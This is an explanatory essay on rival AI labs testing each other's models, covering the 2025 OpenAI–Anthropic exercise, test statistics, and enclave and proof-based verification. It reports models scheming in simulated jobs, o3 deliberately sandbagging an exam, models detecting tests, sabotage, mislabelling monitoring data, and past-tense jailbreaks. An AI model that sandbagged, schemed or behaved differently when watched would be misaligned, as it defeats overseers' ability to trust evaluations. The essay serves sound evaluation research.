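AI developers can examine one another's public models without a treaty, because anyone can pay to use them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with the other's consent and some help, and they published their findings on 27 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), the companies wanted to understand problems that their own tests might have missed.

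A company that tests a rival's model itself doesn't have to wonder whether the rival rushed the tests or reported only the best result. But it can't see the model's weights or records, so it still has to work out what it can infer from the model's replies.

### The exercise of 2025

OpenAI tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) reports reaching the Claude models through a public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, typically filters that screen requests and replies, because they would have interfered with the tests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reasonably describes this as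 special access, although customers were already using all six models.

OpenAI mostly reused tests it had built for its own models. In one group of tests, the model's standing instructions contained a password, and the tester tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 on the easier version. On another prompt of this kind, Opus 4 recognised the attack and reasoned that it must not reveal the password, but it included the password in its explanation for refusing.

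OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help out of a model. It took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, resisted most of the attempts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more often. The Claude models were weakest against questions reworded in the past tense. They sometimes explained how people had done the forbidden thing when they should have refused.

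The factual tests showed that the models differed more in how often they answered than in their knowledge. With web search turned off, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, and Sonnet 4 declined 81 per cent of those about music. OpenAI's models nearly always attempted the short factual questions, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

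The last group of tests checked for scheming, meaning that a model secretly acts against its instructions or lies about what it has done. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had built 13 simulated jobs in which honesty was a disadvantage. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then learns that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each job 100 times. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

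Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. In its report, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes at some length, Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 but wrote that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". Those three were willing to give simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks. Models from both companies flattered users and sometimes endorsed their harmful decisions. The Claude models were more successful at subtle sabotage in the SHADE-Arena test, although success there depends on skill as well as willingness. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

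Both companies warned against reading much into the comparison. OpenAI knew its own models better than Anthropic's and had adapted its tests only slightly, so it did not claim the comparison was exact. Because it had also made the test situations deliberately hard, the failure rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Anthropic said it was studying what the models would try to do if they had the opportunity, and had not estimated how often such opportunities arise or whether the attempts would succeed. It left out o3-pro, a stronger version of o3, because its testing tools did not work well with the model's API.

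### Anthropic closes another account

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked the API access of a different team at OpenAI. It told *Wired*, which reported the news on 1 August 2025, that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. It said it respected the decision but was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

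Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety testing and performance benchmarking. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the ban had nothing to do with the joint exercise. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

There is little reason to doubt them, but safety research and competitive research are hard to separate. A safety researcher testing how well Claude writes code that attacks a computer may send much the same requests as an engineer testing how far ahead Claude is at coding. The company that owns the model decides which of them is breaking the rules.

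### Later attempts, to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published in September 2026. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 gave the terms in its summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The contract would have been more binding than the 2025 arrangement but would not have given either company deeper access to the other's models.

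The talks reached the contract stage and then ended "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests fears about legal liability and copying as the reasons, but these are largely his own inferences.

Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that in July 2026 Elon Musk, whose business interests include a competing AI developer, called for rivals to review the most advanced models before release. As a first step, he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Pre-release review would fill the largest gap in both the 2025 exercise and the abandoned contract, since neither covered a model while its developer was still deciding whether to sell it.

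The exchange that did go ahead concerned a threat the companies share, and it is closer to the CCM than the testing is. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies began pooling information in April to detect Chinese competitors that were collecting their models' outputs to copy the models.

In September OpenAI also said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies were planning their own standards body and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Such a body could settle which tests everyone should run, but that would not by itself give anyone better access to a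 rival's model.

No second joint exercise appears to have taken place by early December 2026, but Anthropic has kept testing rivals' public models on its own. In October 2025, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*, it gave models from four developers, including Anthropic itself, more than 300,000 queries that forced a choice between conflicting values. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) extended the work to models from six developers, two of them Chinese.

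### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a developer sends a rival's model 3,000 requests, each of which might draw out a dangerous reply, and gets no dangerous replies. If the model fails at some fixed rate *p*, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

A model with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent would therefore have had less than one chance in twenty of passing every test. Statisticians say that the rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows for up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. When a model passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on its failure rate at this confidence level.

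| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The model might never fail, but it could also be well below the ceiling and still fail quite often. A model with a failure rate of 0.02 per cent would pass all 3,000 tests 55 per cent of the time, and would then fail about 200 times in a million uses. That would be an excellent record for wrong birth dates but a terrible one for usable instructions for making a pathogen. A rival would need about 15,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate that high, and about three million to rule out one failure in a million.

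Tests can be less independent than they seem. On the CCM circuit that OP-20-G checked in early 1944, the key made all five rotors repeat on seven days out of 69. An analyst who picked one day at random had about a 90% chance of missing those seven, and could then have examined 3,000 of that day's messages without finding a full repeat. All 3,000 would have used the same wheel order, so for this purpose they counted as a single test.

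OpenAI's scheming tests have the same problem. If a model passed all 1,300 runs, 100 for each of 13 jobs, a fair estimate of its failure rate on those jobs would be below 0.23 per cent. For jobs that OpenAI did not think of, the sample size is closer to 13 than to 1,300. Even if the jobs were picked at random, passing all 13 would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model would fail in fewer than 21 per cent of such situations.

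The calculation also holds only if the scorer catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the ceiling for 3,000 tests doubles to 0.2 per cent. OpenAI scored the jailbreak replies with an automatic grader, which mostly made the opposite mistake of marking safe replies as failures. In one test, a landlord who despised disabled people and families with babies asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of admitting it. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a reminder of fair-housing law, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. The grader made such errors on every model, but more often on the two Claude models. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models came from the grader's errors.

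Grading errors are especially likely when a company tests a rival's model, because it designs its grader around the way its own models refuse. The remedy is to read many transcripts by hand, as OpenAI did.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

A failure rate from tests applies to ordinary use only if the tests are representative of that use, and OpenAI did not intend its tests to be. For example, when the models can search the web, they do so well on the factual questions that the test becomes almost trivial.

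Testing both companies' models under the same conditions can also make a test less realistic. In one test, OpenAI told the models to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, and then tried to talk them into giving it. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from the business that uses them, and with that layer o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left the layer out of the main comparison because the Claude models had no equivalent. That comparison therefore shows GPT-4.1 in a weaker configuration than a tutoring company would probably use.

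For deliberate misuse, the error can go the other way, with an average failure rate understating the risk. An average over many prompts is a reasonable guide to what will happen to ordinary users, who don't coordinate. But an attacker who finds one phrasing that works will keep using it and can tell other people. Opus 4's average failure rate is irrelevant to someone who knows it will answer a particular question when the question is put in the past tense. OpenAI's main jailbreak score partly allows for this because it is based on only the most harmful tenth of the attempts.

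A rival has more trouble making its tests realistic than the developer does, because the developer has records of how customers use its model. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure of how easily its automated coding tests can be distinguished from real sessions, and used it to study the effect of giving the tester resources from an actual deployment. An outside company would normally lack such resources and have to guess what they look like.

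A method for forecasting rare behaviours, which Anthropic published in February 2025, partly removes the need for millions of tests. It estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it did. The tester measures how much the risk of the most dangerous prompt rises as the sample grows, for example from ten prompts to 100. If the trend is regular, the tester can extend it to the much larger number of prompts that customers will send. The method assumes that customers' prompts come from the same kind of distribution as the tester's, so it cannot make up for a test set that leaves out an important kind of use.

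### Is it the same model?

OpenAI had Anthropic's word that the model answering its requests was Opus 4. There is no sign that it was anything else, and Anthropic would have gained little by cheating in a voluntary exercise. The temptation to cheat would be greater if a rival's verdict could delay a release. The tested company could send the tester's requests to a more cautious model and everyone else's to the usual one. It would know which requests to divert, because relaxing the filters for a tester requires knowing which account the tester is using.

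Providers do sometimes substitute one model for another, often for mundane reasons such as saving money. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin checked 31 commercial services that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves and compare many replies to the same prompts. At 11 of the services, the replies followed a measurably different pattern from those of the original models.

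A rival testing a closed model has no genuine copy to compare it with, but it could send the same prompts through its testing account and through an ordinary customer account that the developer does not link to it. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the developer is serving the two accounts differently. The testing account's relaxed filters are meant to change some replies, so the tester would have to use harmless prompts that no filter would affect. This method does not work for an unreleased model, which has no customer accounts.

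The comparison also catches only fairly crude switches. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that methods which rely on the text of the replies struggle when a provider uses a slightly compressed copy of the model, substitutes another model for only some requests, or recognises well-known test questions and sends just those to the genuine model. Hardware or mathematical proof would show more directly which model ran.

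Newer designs may make it less clear what counts as the same model. In July 2026, Anthropic described a training method that confines knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses to separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off to keep dangerous knowledge from people who should not have it. But if a developer switches a module off for the tester and on for a trusted customer, the tester will correctly report that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, and the developer can truthfully say that the tester and the customer used the same weights.

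Even if both companies are completely honest, their results can be out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic tested the models that powered ChatGPT in early summer 2025. OpenAI launched their successor, GPT-5, in early August, about three weeks before the two companies published, and the exercise did not cover it.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a cipher machine works the same way in a test as in a war. OpenAI found that both companies' reasoning models sometimes recognized, without being told, that they were in a test. Faced with the supervisor who wanted a promise, Opus 4 noted that the offer made no sense and concluded that it might be a test of decision-making under pressure. On an impossible programming task, o3 concluded that it was probably in a "honeypot", a trap set to see whether it would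 cheat. OpenAI acknowledged that such awareness makes the results harder to interpret.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, also from 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. In September of that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly. The training greatly reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models mention more often that they were being tested. Further experiments indicated that recognising a test made the models behave better, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

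In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to invent situations that test another. The new version makes these situations harder to recognise as tests. Testers can probably keep making their tests more realistic, but models are also getting better at spotting the signs of a test.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Out of 3,000 tests, only the 300 it failed to recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it passes those too, the ceiling on its failure rate is 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised. Counting how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning gives only a rough estimate. Anthropic found in April 2025 that such reasoning does not always reflect how models reached their answers.

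Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, can make a model look less capable in tests than it is. OpenAI gave o3 an exam after leading it to believe that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored high. In its reasoning, o3 explicitly planned to stay at exactly 50 per cent and picked out questions to get wrong. OpenAI could read that reasoning, but a rival that saw only the score would have underestimated the model. Opus 4 was harder to read because it tended to avoid words that suggested lying, even when it misled people.

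A model can sandbag without planning to. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude models sometimes claimed they couldn't do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise do, instead of simply refusing. A rival might record this as a missing ability. The next month, Anthropic found that models could deliberately do poor work on machine-learning experiments without being caught by other AI models that it had only instructed to watch for this.

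None of this means that the models on sale in 2025 were hiding great dangers. OpenAI stressed that it had tested them far outside normal conditions, and the o3 exam included a reason the model might want to fail. In January 2026 Anthropic also reported that its pre-release audits had some success in catching models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. That is encouraging, but open sabotage is the easiest kind to catch, and Anthropic had made the models itself.

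### What an outsider can find

Friedman broke Hebern's rotor machine using only enciphered messages, so testing outputs alone can expose a serious fault. Most of the difficulties described above arise when a test finds no fault. A dangerous reply counts as a failure even if the prompt was unrealistic.

Rivals can help with this testing because they look in different places. Anthropic argued that there are so many ways to design a scenario that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful ones. If a developer's own tests miss 30 per cent of serious faults and a rival's tests miss half, the two together would miss only 15 per cent, provided that their misses are independent. If the rival catches only faults that the developer has already found, the figure stays at 30 per cent.

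Some evidence from the exercise suggests that the companies test for different things. In the maths-tutor test, o3 was more likely to give up the answer when the request came with an appeal to authority or kindness, such as helping a blind student. Sonnet 4 resisted those appeals but was more likely to accept that the rules had changed mid-conversation. Developers build tests around the failures they see in their own models, so two companies whose models fail differently should build different tests. Anthropic also tested subjects that OpenAI described as less conventional, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

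OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, and that its own tests had also shown the strengths of its reasoning models. Its account describes no serious fault that it first learned about from Anthropic, though it would have been reluctant to admit that a finding about its own products surprised it. The exercise is stronger evidence that rivals can confirm each other's findings than that they can make new ones.

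Tests built around one company's failures can also be too easy for another company's models. The Claude models did very well at sticking to their original instructions when users pressed them to deviate. OpenAI said it expected this, because its testers had found those conversations by attacking OpenAI's models. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence that a rival's model is robust. If the model fails a test written for a different model, the weakness may be general.

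The 2026 tests are better evidence that outside testing produces useful information. Anthropic was looking for serious misbehaviour, and in models from several developers it found sabotage of computer code, help with fraud, and false labels on data meant for monitoring AI. It also tested its own models, and it did not need a joint exercise to test the others. Outsiders who are not competitors can also do this work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their use of independent evaluators, although there are doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the evaluators are.

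A rival that can test only public models cannot find their faults until after release. GPT-4o had been public for more than a year when Anthropic reported how readily it would help with dangerous requests. OpenAI could use that finding to improve later models, but not to decide whether to release GPT-4o.

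## Proving which model was tested without revealing it

A developer that wants a rival to assess an unreleased model could send the weights, but the rival would then have the model. If the developer instead gave the rival an account to question the model, the developer would see the questions, and the rival would have to trust the developer about which model was answering. Cryptographers have developed ways to keep each company's secret from the other and still produce a result that both can check.

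### Committing to a set of weights

A commitment lets a developer fix its choice of model today without showing the model to anyone. The developer cannot later switch models and claim that nothing has changed. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits and usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint, or to make two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

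A plain fingerprint can still reveal which model a developer used. If the developer had secretly built its product on a published model without changing it, a rival could fingerprint the published weights and notice the match. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the file before fingerprinting it.

A developer can also commit to a model in a way that lets it reveal one piece at a time. It cuts the file into about a million blocks and fingerprints each one. It then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, which takes 20 rounds. To show that a block belongs to the committed file, the developer reveals that block and 20 fingerprints, and the checker uses them to recompute the final fingerprint.

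Commitments make selective reporting harder. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best score. If developers had to commit to a version in a public log before each test, anyone could count the versions tested, though not the developers' private practice runs on similar questions.

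The fingerprint is useful to a rival only once it has been computed from the weights that actually ran, which only the developer has. A sealed processor can compute it from those weights.

### A processor that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the operating system cannot reach this memory either, and the debugging features engineers normally use to watch a program are switched off.

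The enclave can also prove what software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of fingerprints, producing what is called an attestation.

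Before sending anything secret, a user asks for an attestation that includes a random number the user chose, which prevents the owner from replaying an old attestation. The user then compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. Working out the expected fingerprints requires the source code and a way to build the same program from it, bit for bit. Without that, as Trask and colleagues point out, the user knows that the software is fixed but not what it does. If the fingerprints match, the user encrypts the data so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

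The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which holds the certificates and keeps the lowest layers of software closed. Enclaves also have known weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from effects such as timing, and memory aliasing, in which the attacker makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Attacks are much easier with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could tap the connection between processor and memory and recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could forge an attestation for a test that never ran in an enclave.

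Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious, in a system that processes WhatsApp users' messages in enclaves. In one case, the system read its settings files after the chip had taken the fingerprints, so an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to load malicious code without changing the attestation.

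### Enclave tests from 2024 to 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with data its owners will not share, ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a test on an Nvidia H100 AI processor, with a public model in place of one of Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test used five rows of a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took less than two hours and that Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its questions. Neither side had a real secret at stake, so the trial mainly showed that the parts worked together.

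Schnabl and colleagues published a more complete procedure the next year. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of tokens cost $2.61 on those processors without an enclave, and 12 cents on a graphics processor, which produced 202 tokens a second. Using ordinary processors instead of a graphics processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled it.

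Compressing the model to fit into the enclave's memory lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. The enclave can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one, but it cannot show that the two behave alike.

The Google DeepMind pilot announced in August 2026 was the first test with real secrets on both sides. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model Google had released the year before. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and their subjects included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

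Keeping test questions secret is worth some effort. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of training on leaked test questions in about half of them.

The pilot ran on one H100. Trask and colleagues say that secrecy accounts for less than 5 per cent of the computing, although this figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Larger models will need many processors in a sealed cluster, which the team has not yet tried. The paper does not report Gemini's scores, so the pilot provides evidence only about the method.

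### Proof by arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trust in a chip, only mathematics and correct software. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company can use one to show that its model has some property, such as accuracy, on a given set of test data. Here the company would prove that it has weights that match a given commitment and produce a given reply to a given question.

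It may seem that the only way to check such a claim is to run the model again. But most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and there is a quick way to check a multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that table X times table Y equals table Z, and each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying X by Y again would take a billion small multiplications. The checker instead picks a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and tests whether

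X(Y*r*) = Z*r*,

which takes three million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near two billion, like a clock with that many hours, a wrong Z passes at most once in two billion tries. The developer cannot prepare for the check because it has to commit to Z before it learns *r*.

Proof systems for language models apply more elaborate checks of this sort to every step of the calculation. The checker works with commitments to the tables instead of the tables themselves, and the developer adds random masks so that the numbers it reveals give no information about the weights.

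Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) showed how a developer could prove a benchmark score without releasing the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, another 2024 system, at 388 seconds for one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system Solberg built at MoonMath.ai. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

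| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second |
| Computing, compared with just running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
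| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two systems' overheads were measured against different ways of running the model, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Both overheads are low enough for a test of short questions. At FlashProve's speed, 3,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one processor about eight hours. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 3,000 of them would cost $192. Tests in which a model works for hours as an agent would take much more time and money, and FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time.

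Solberg, who has a competing system to promote, lists further limits of FlashProve but also credits it with smaller proofs and faster handling of models of its type. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. A shortened reply also passes as a complete one, so a developer could cut a reply off just before it became dangerous. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

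Neither system's proof covers the exact model a developer normally sells. Commercial models calculate with rounded fractions, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once. Exact proofs need whole numbers, so both systems replace the model with a whole-number version. Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time, and FlashProve's agreed a little over 90 per cent. A developer could make the proof cover its actual product by selling the whole-number version, if customers accepted it.

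*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the ordinary model's calculation instead, by checking random samples of it and allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be strict enough to catch a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, but it is too lenient for safety, where changing a few words can turn a refusal into instructions. The system can lower the limit to one tenth of the tokens, with about 6.6 times as much checking.

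Proofs about how a developer trained its model are less advanced. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proved that committed weights came from training on committed data, so others could check the data for copyrighted material without seeing it. It covered image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, and its method revealed the models' architecture. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving a 512-token sample takes 131 seconds, whereas developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens.

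Any of these systems also depends on its code. Anthropic and its partners used the proof checker Lean to prove FlashProve's protocol correct but, as Pogorelec notes, they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match.

### Developers A and B run a test

Suppose developer A is about to release a model, and developer B wants to know whether it will help people make pathogens. A will not hand over the weights, and B will not show A its questions, because A could train the model to answer them. A zero-knowledge proof alone would not be enough, because A would have to read the questions to produce it. So they use an enclave, roughly as Schnabl and colleagues propose.

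First, companies A and B agree on a program that loads a model, feeds it questions, scores the replies and releases only the score. Each company reads the source code, builds the program itself and checks that its copy has the same fingerprint as the other's. A then publishes a commitment to its weights, and B publishes a commitment to its questions. They rent a machine with an enclave from a cloud company that neither owns.

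Both companies check the enclave's attestation before they send it their encrypted files. The enclave fingerprints the files and stops if either one doesn't match its commitment. Otherwise it runs the test, signs a statement containing the score and all the fingerprints, and shuts down. Some months later, B checks that A is selling the same model that was tested.

| Step | What it proves | What A and B still take on trust |
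|---|---|---|
| Agree on the software | Both have the same program | That they have noticed any faults in it |
| Commit | Neither can change its files after seeing the score | That A has chosen the model it means to sell, and that B's questions are fair |
| Check the attestation | A genuine chip is running the agreed program | The chip's manufacturer, and the cloud company's guards |
| Run the test | This model got this score on these questions | That the scoring is right, and that the model behaves the same way outside the test |
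| Check the model on sale | The replies B checked came from the committed weights | The replies B did not check, and everything around the weights |

The agreed program corresponds to the CCM's common rotors. Both companies have a complete copy, and either can experiment with it freely without learning the other's secrets. B could run the program on an open model it knows is dangerous and see whether the model scores badly. The US Navy's laboratory found the CCM's short cycle through experiments of this kind. But A still has to load a model that B cannot inspect.

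A also has to supply its own code for running the model, and that code may be as secret as the weights. B cannot read it, so B cannot directly check whether the code copies the questions and sends them to A. Trask and colleagues suggest letting A black out the secret passages while the software confirms that they use only harmless operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. In the pilot, however, Google's code used too many proprietary operations for this to work. AVERI was told about the problem and went ahead anyway, so the promise that Google could not see the questions rested partly on trust in Google.

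Google also owned the cloud where the test ran, and its services signed and verified the attestation. That was reasonable for a pilot between cooperating organisations. A rival would probably insist on using hardware in somebody else's building, because a person with physical access could tamper with the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the secrets, and breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

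If only the score is released, nobody can read the replies to check the grading. OpenAI found by reading replies that its automatic grader had misjudged the Claude models. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and graded them. A might not want a competitor to have its model's answers to questions about pathogens, but it could let B see a random sample or let a neutral grader read all of them. A also has reason to want a neutral grader, because if the score is bad, A cannot look at the questions to see whether they were fair.

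### Checking the model on sale

The last step is the hardest. In Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, A would run its public service in enclaves too. Each enclave would fingerprint the weights as it loaded them, start only if they matched the tested model, and attach a signed statement to every reply. But A would have to move its whole service onto hardware that supports this, and Song writes that attestation does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

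A could instead produce zero-knowledge proofs on demand. B would collect replies through ordinary customer accounts and ask A to prove a random sample of them. If A secretly answered 5 per cent of requests with another model, 59 random checks would give B a 95 per cent chance of catching it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If A did so for 1 per cent of requests, B would need 299 checks for the same chance. Proving a reply costs 72 times as much as producing it, so A could not afford to prove every reply, but it could easily prove a few hundred. Anthropic says one possible use of such proofs is checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast developers may advance.

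A model can behave differently even if its weights stay the same, because A may remove filters or change hidden instructions that were in place during the test. A can commit to the filters and instructions as well, but then every routine change to the product would break the commitment and require a new test. B also learns nothing about a model that A never committed to, such as a stronger one that A uses only inside the company.

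### Warheads that inspectors may not see

Arms control offers a closer parallel to this problem than the CCM does. A treaty might require a country to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads. Inspectors would need to know that the objects entering the dismantling plant were real warheads, but looking inside one would reveal how to build it.

An older approach used an "information barrier", a device that measured the warhead and showed only a green or red light. Whoever built the device could rig it to show green or to record the secrets. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) says that building one both sides can trust has proved difficult. An enclave that releases only a test score is also an information barrier and has much the same weakness.

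In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. The inspectors first need one warhead they are sure is genuine, perhaps taken from a missile they picked themselves. The host country must then show that the other warheads are identical to it. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead to a row of detectors, which are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host exposes the detectors beforehand to the negative of that picture. *ZKPs* (2020) compares the result to laying a positive photograph over its negative, which gives an even grey.

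Suppose there are three detectors, and with nothing in the way the beam would leave 1,000 bubbles in each. These counts are invented.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host puts in beforehand | 400 | 800 | 300 |
| Bubbles added through a genuine warhead | 600 | 200 | 700 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Bubbles added through a fake with a part missing | 600 | 500 | 700 |
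| **Total for the fake** | **1,000** | **1,300** | **1,000** |

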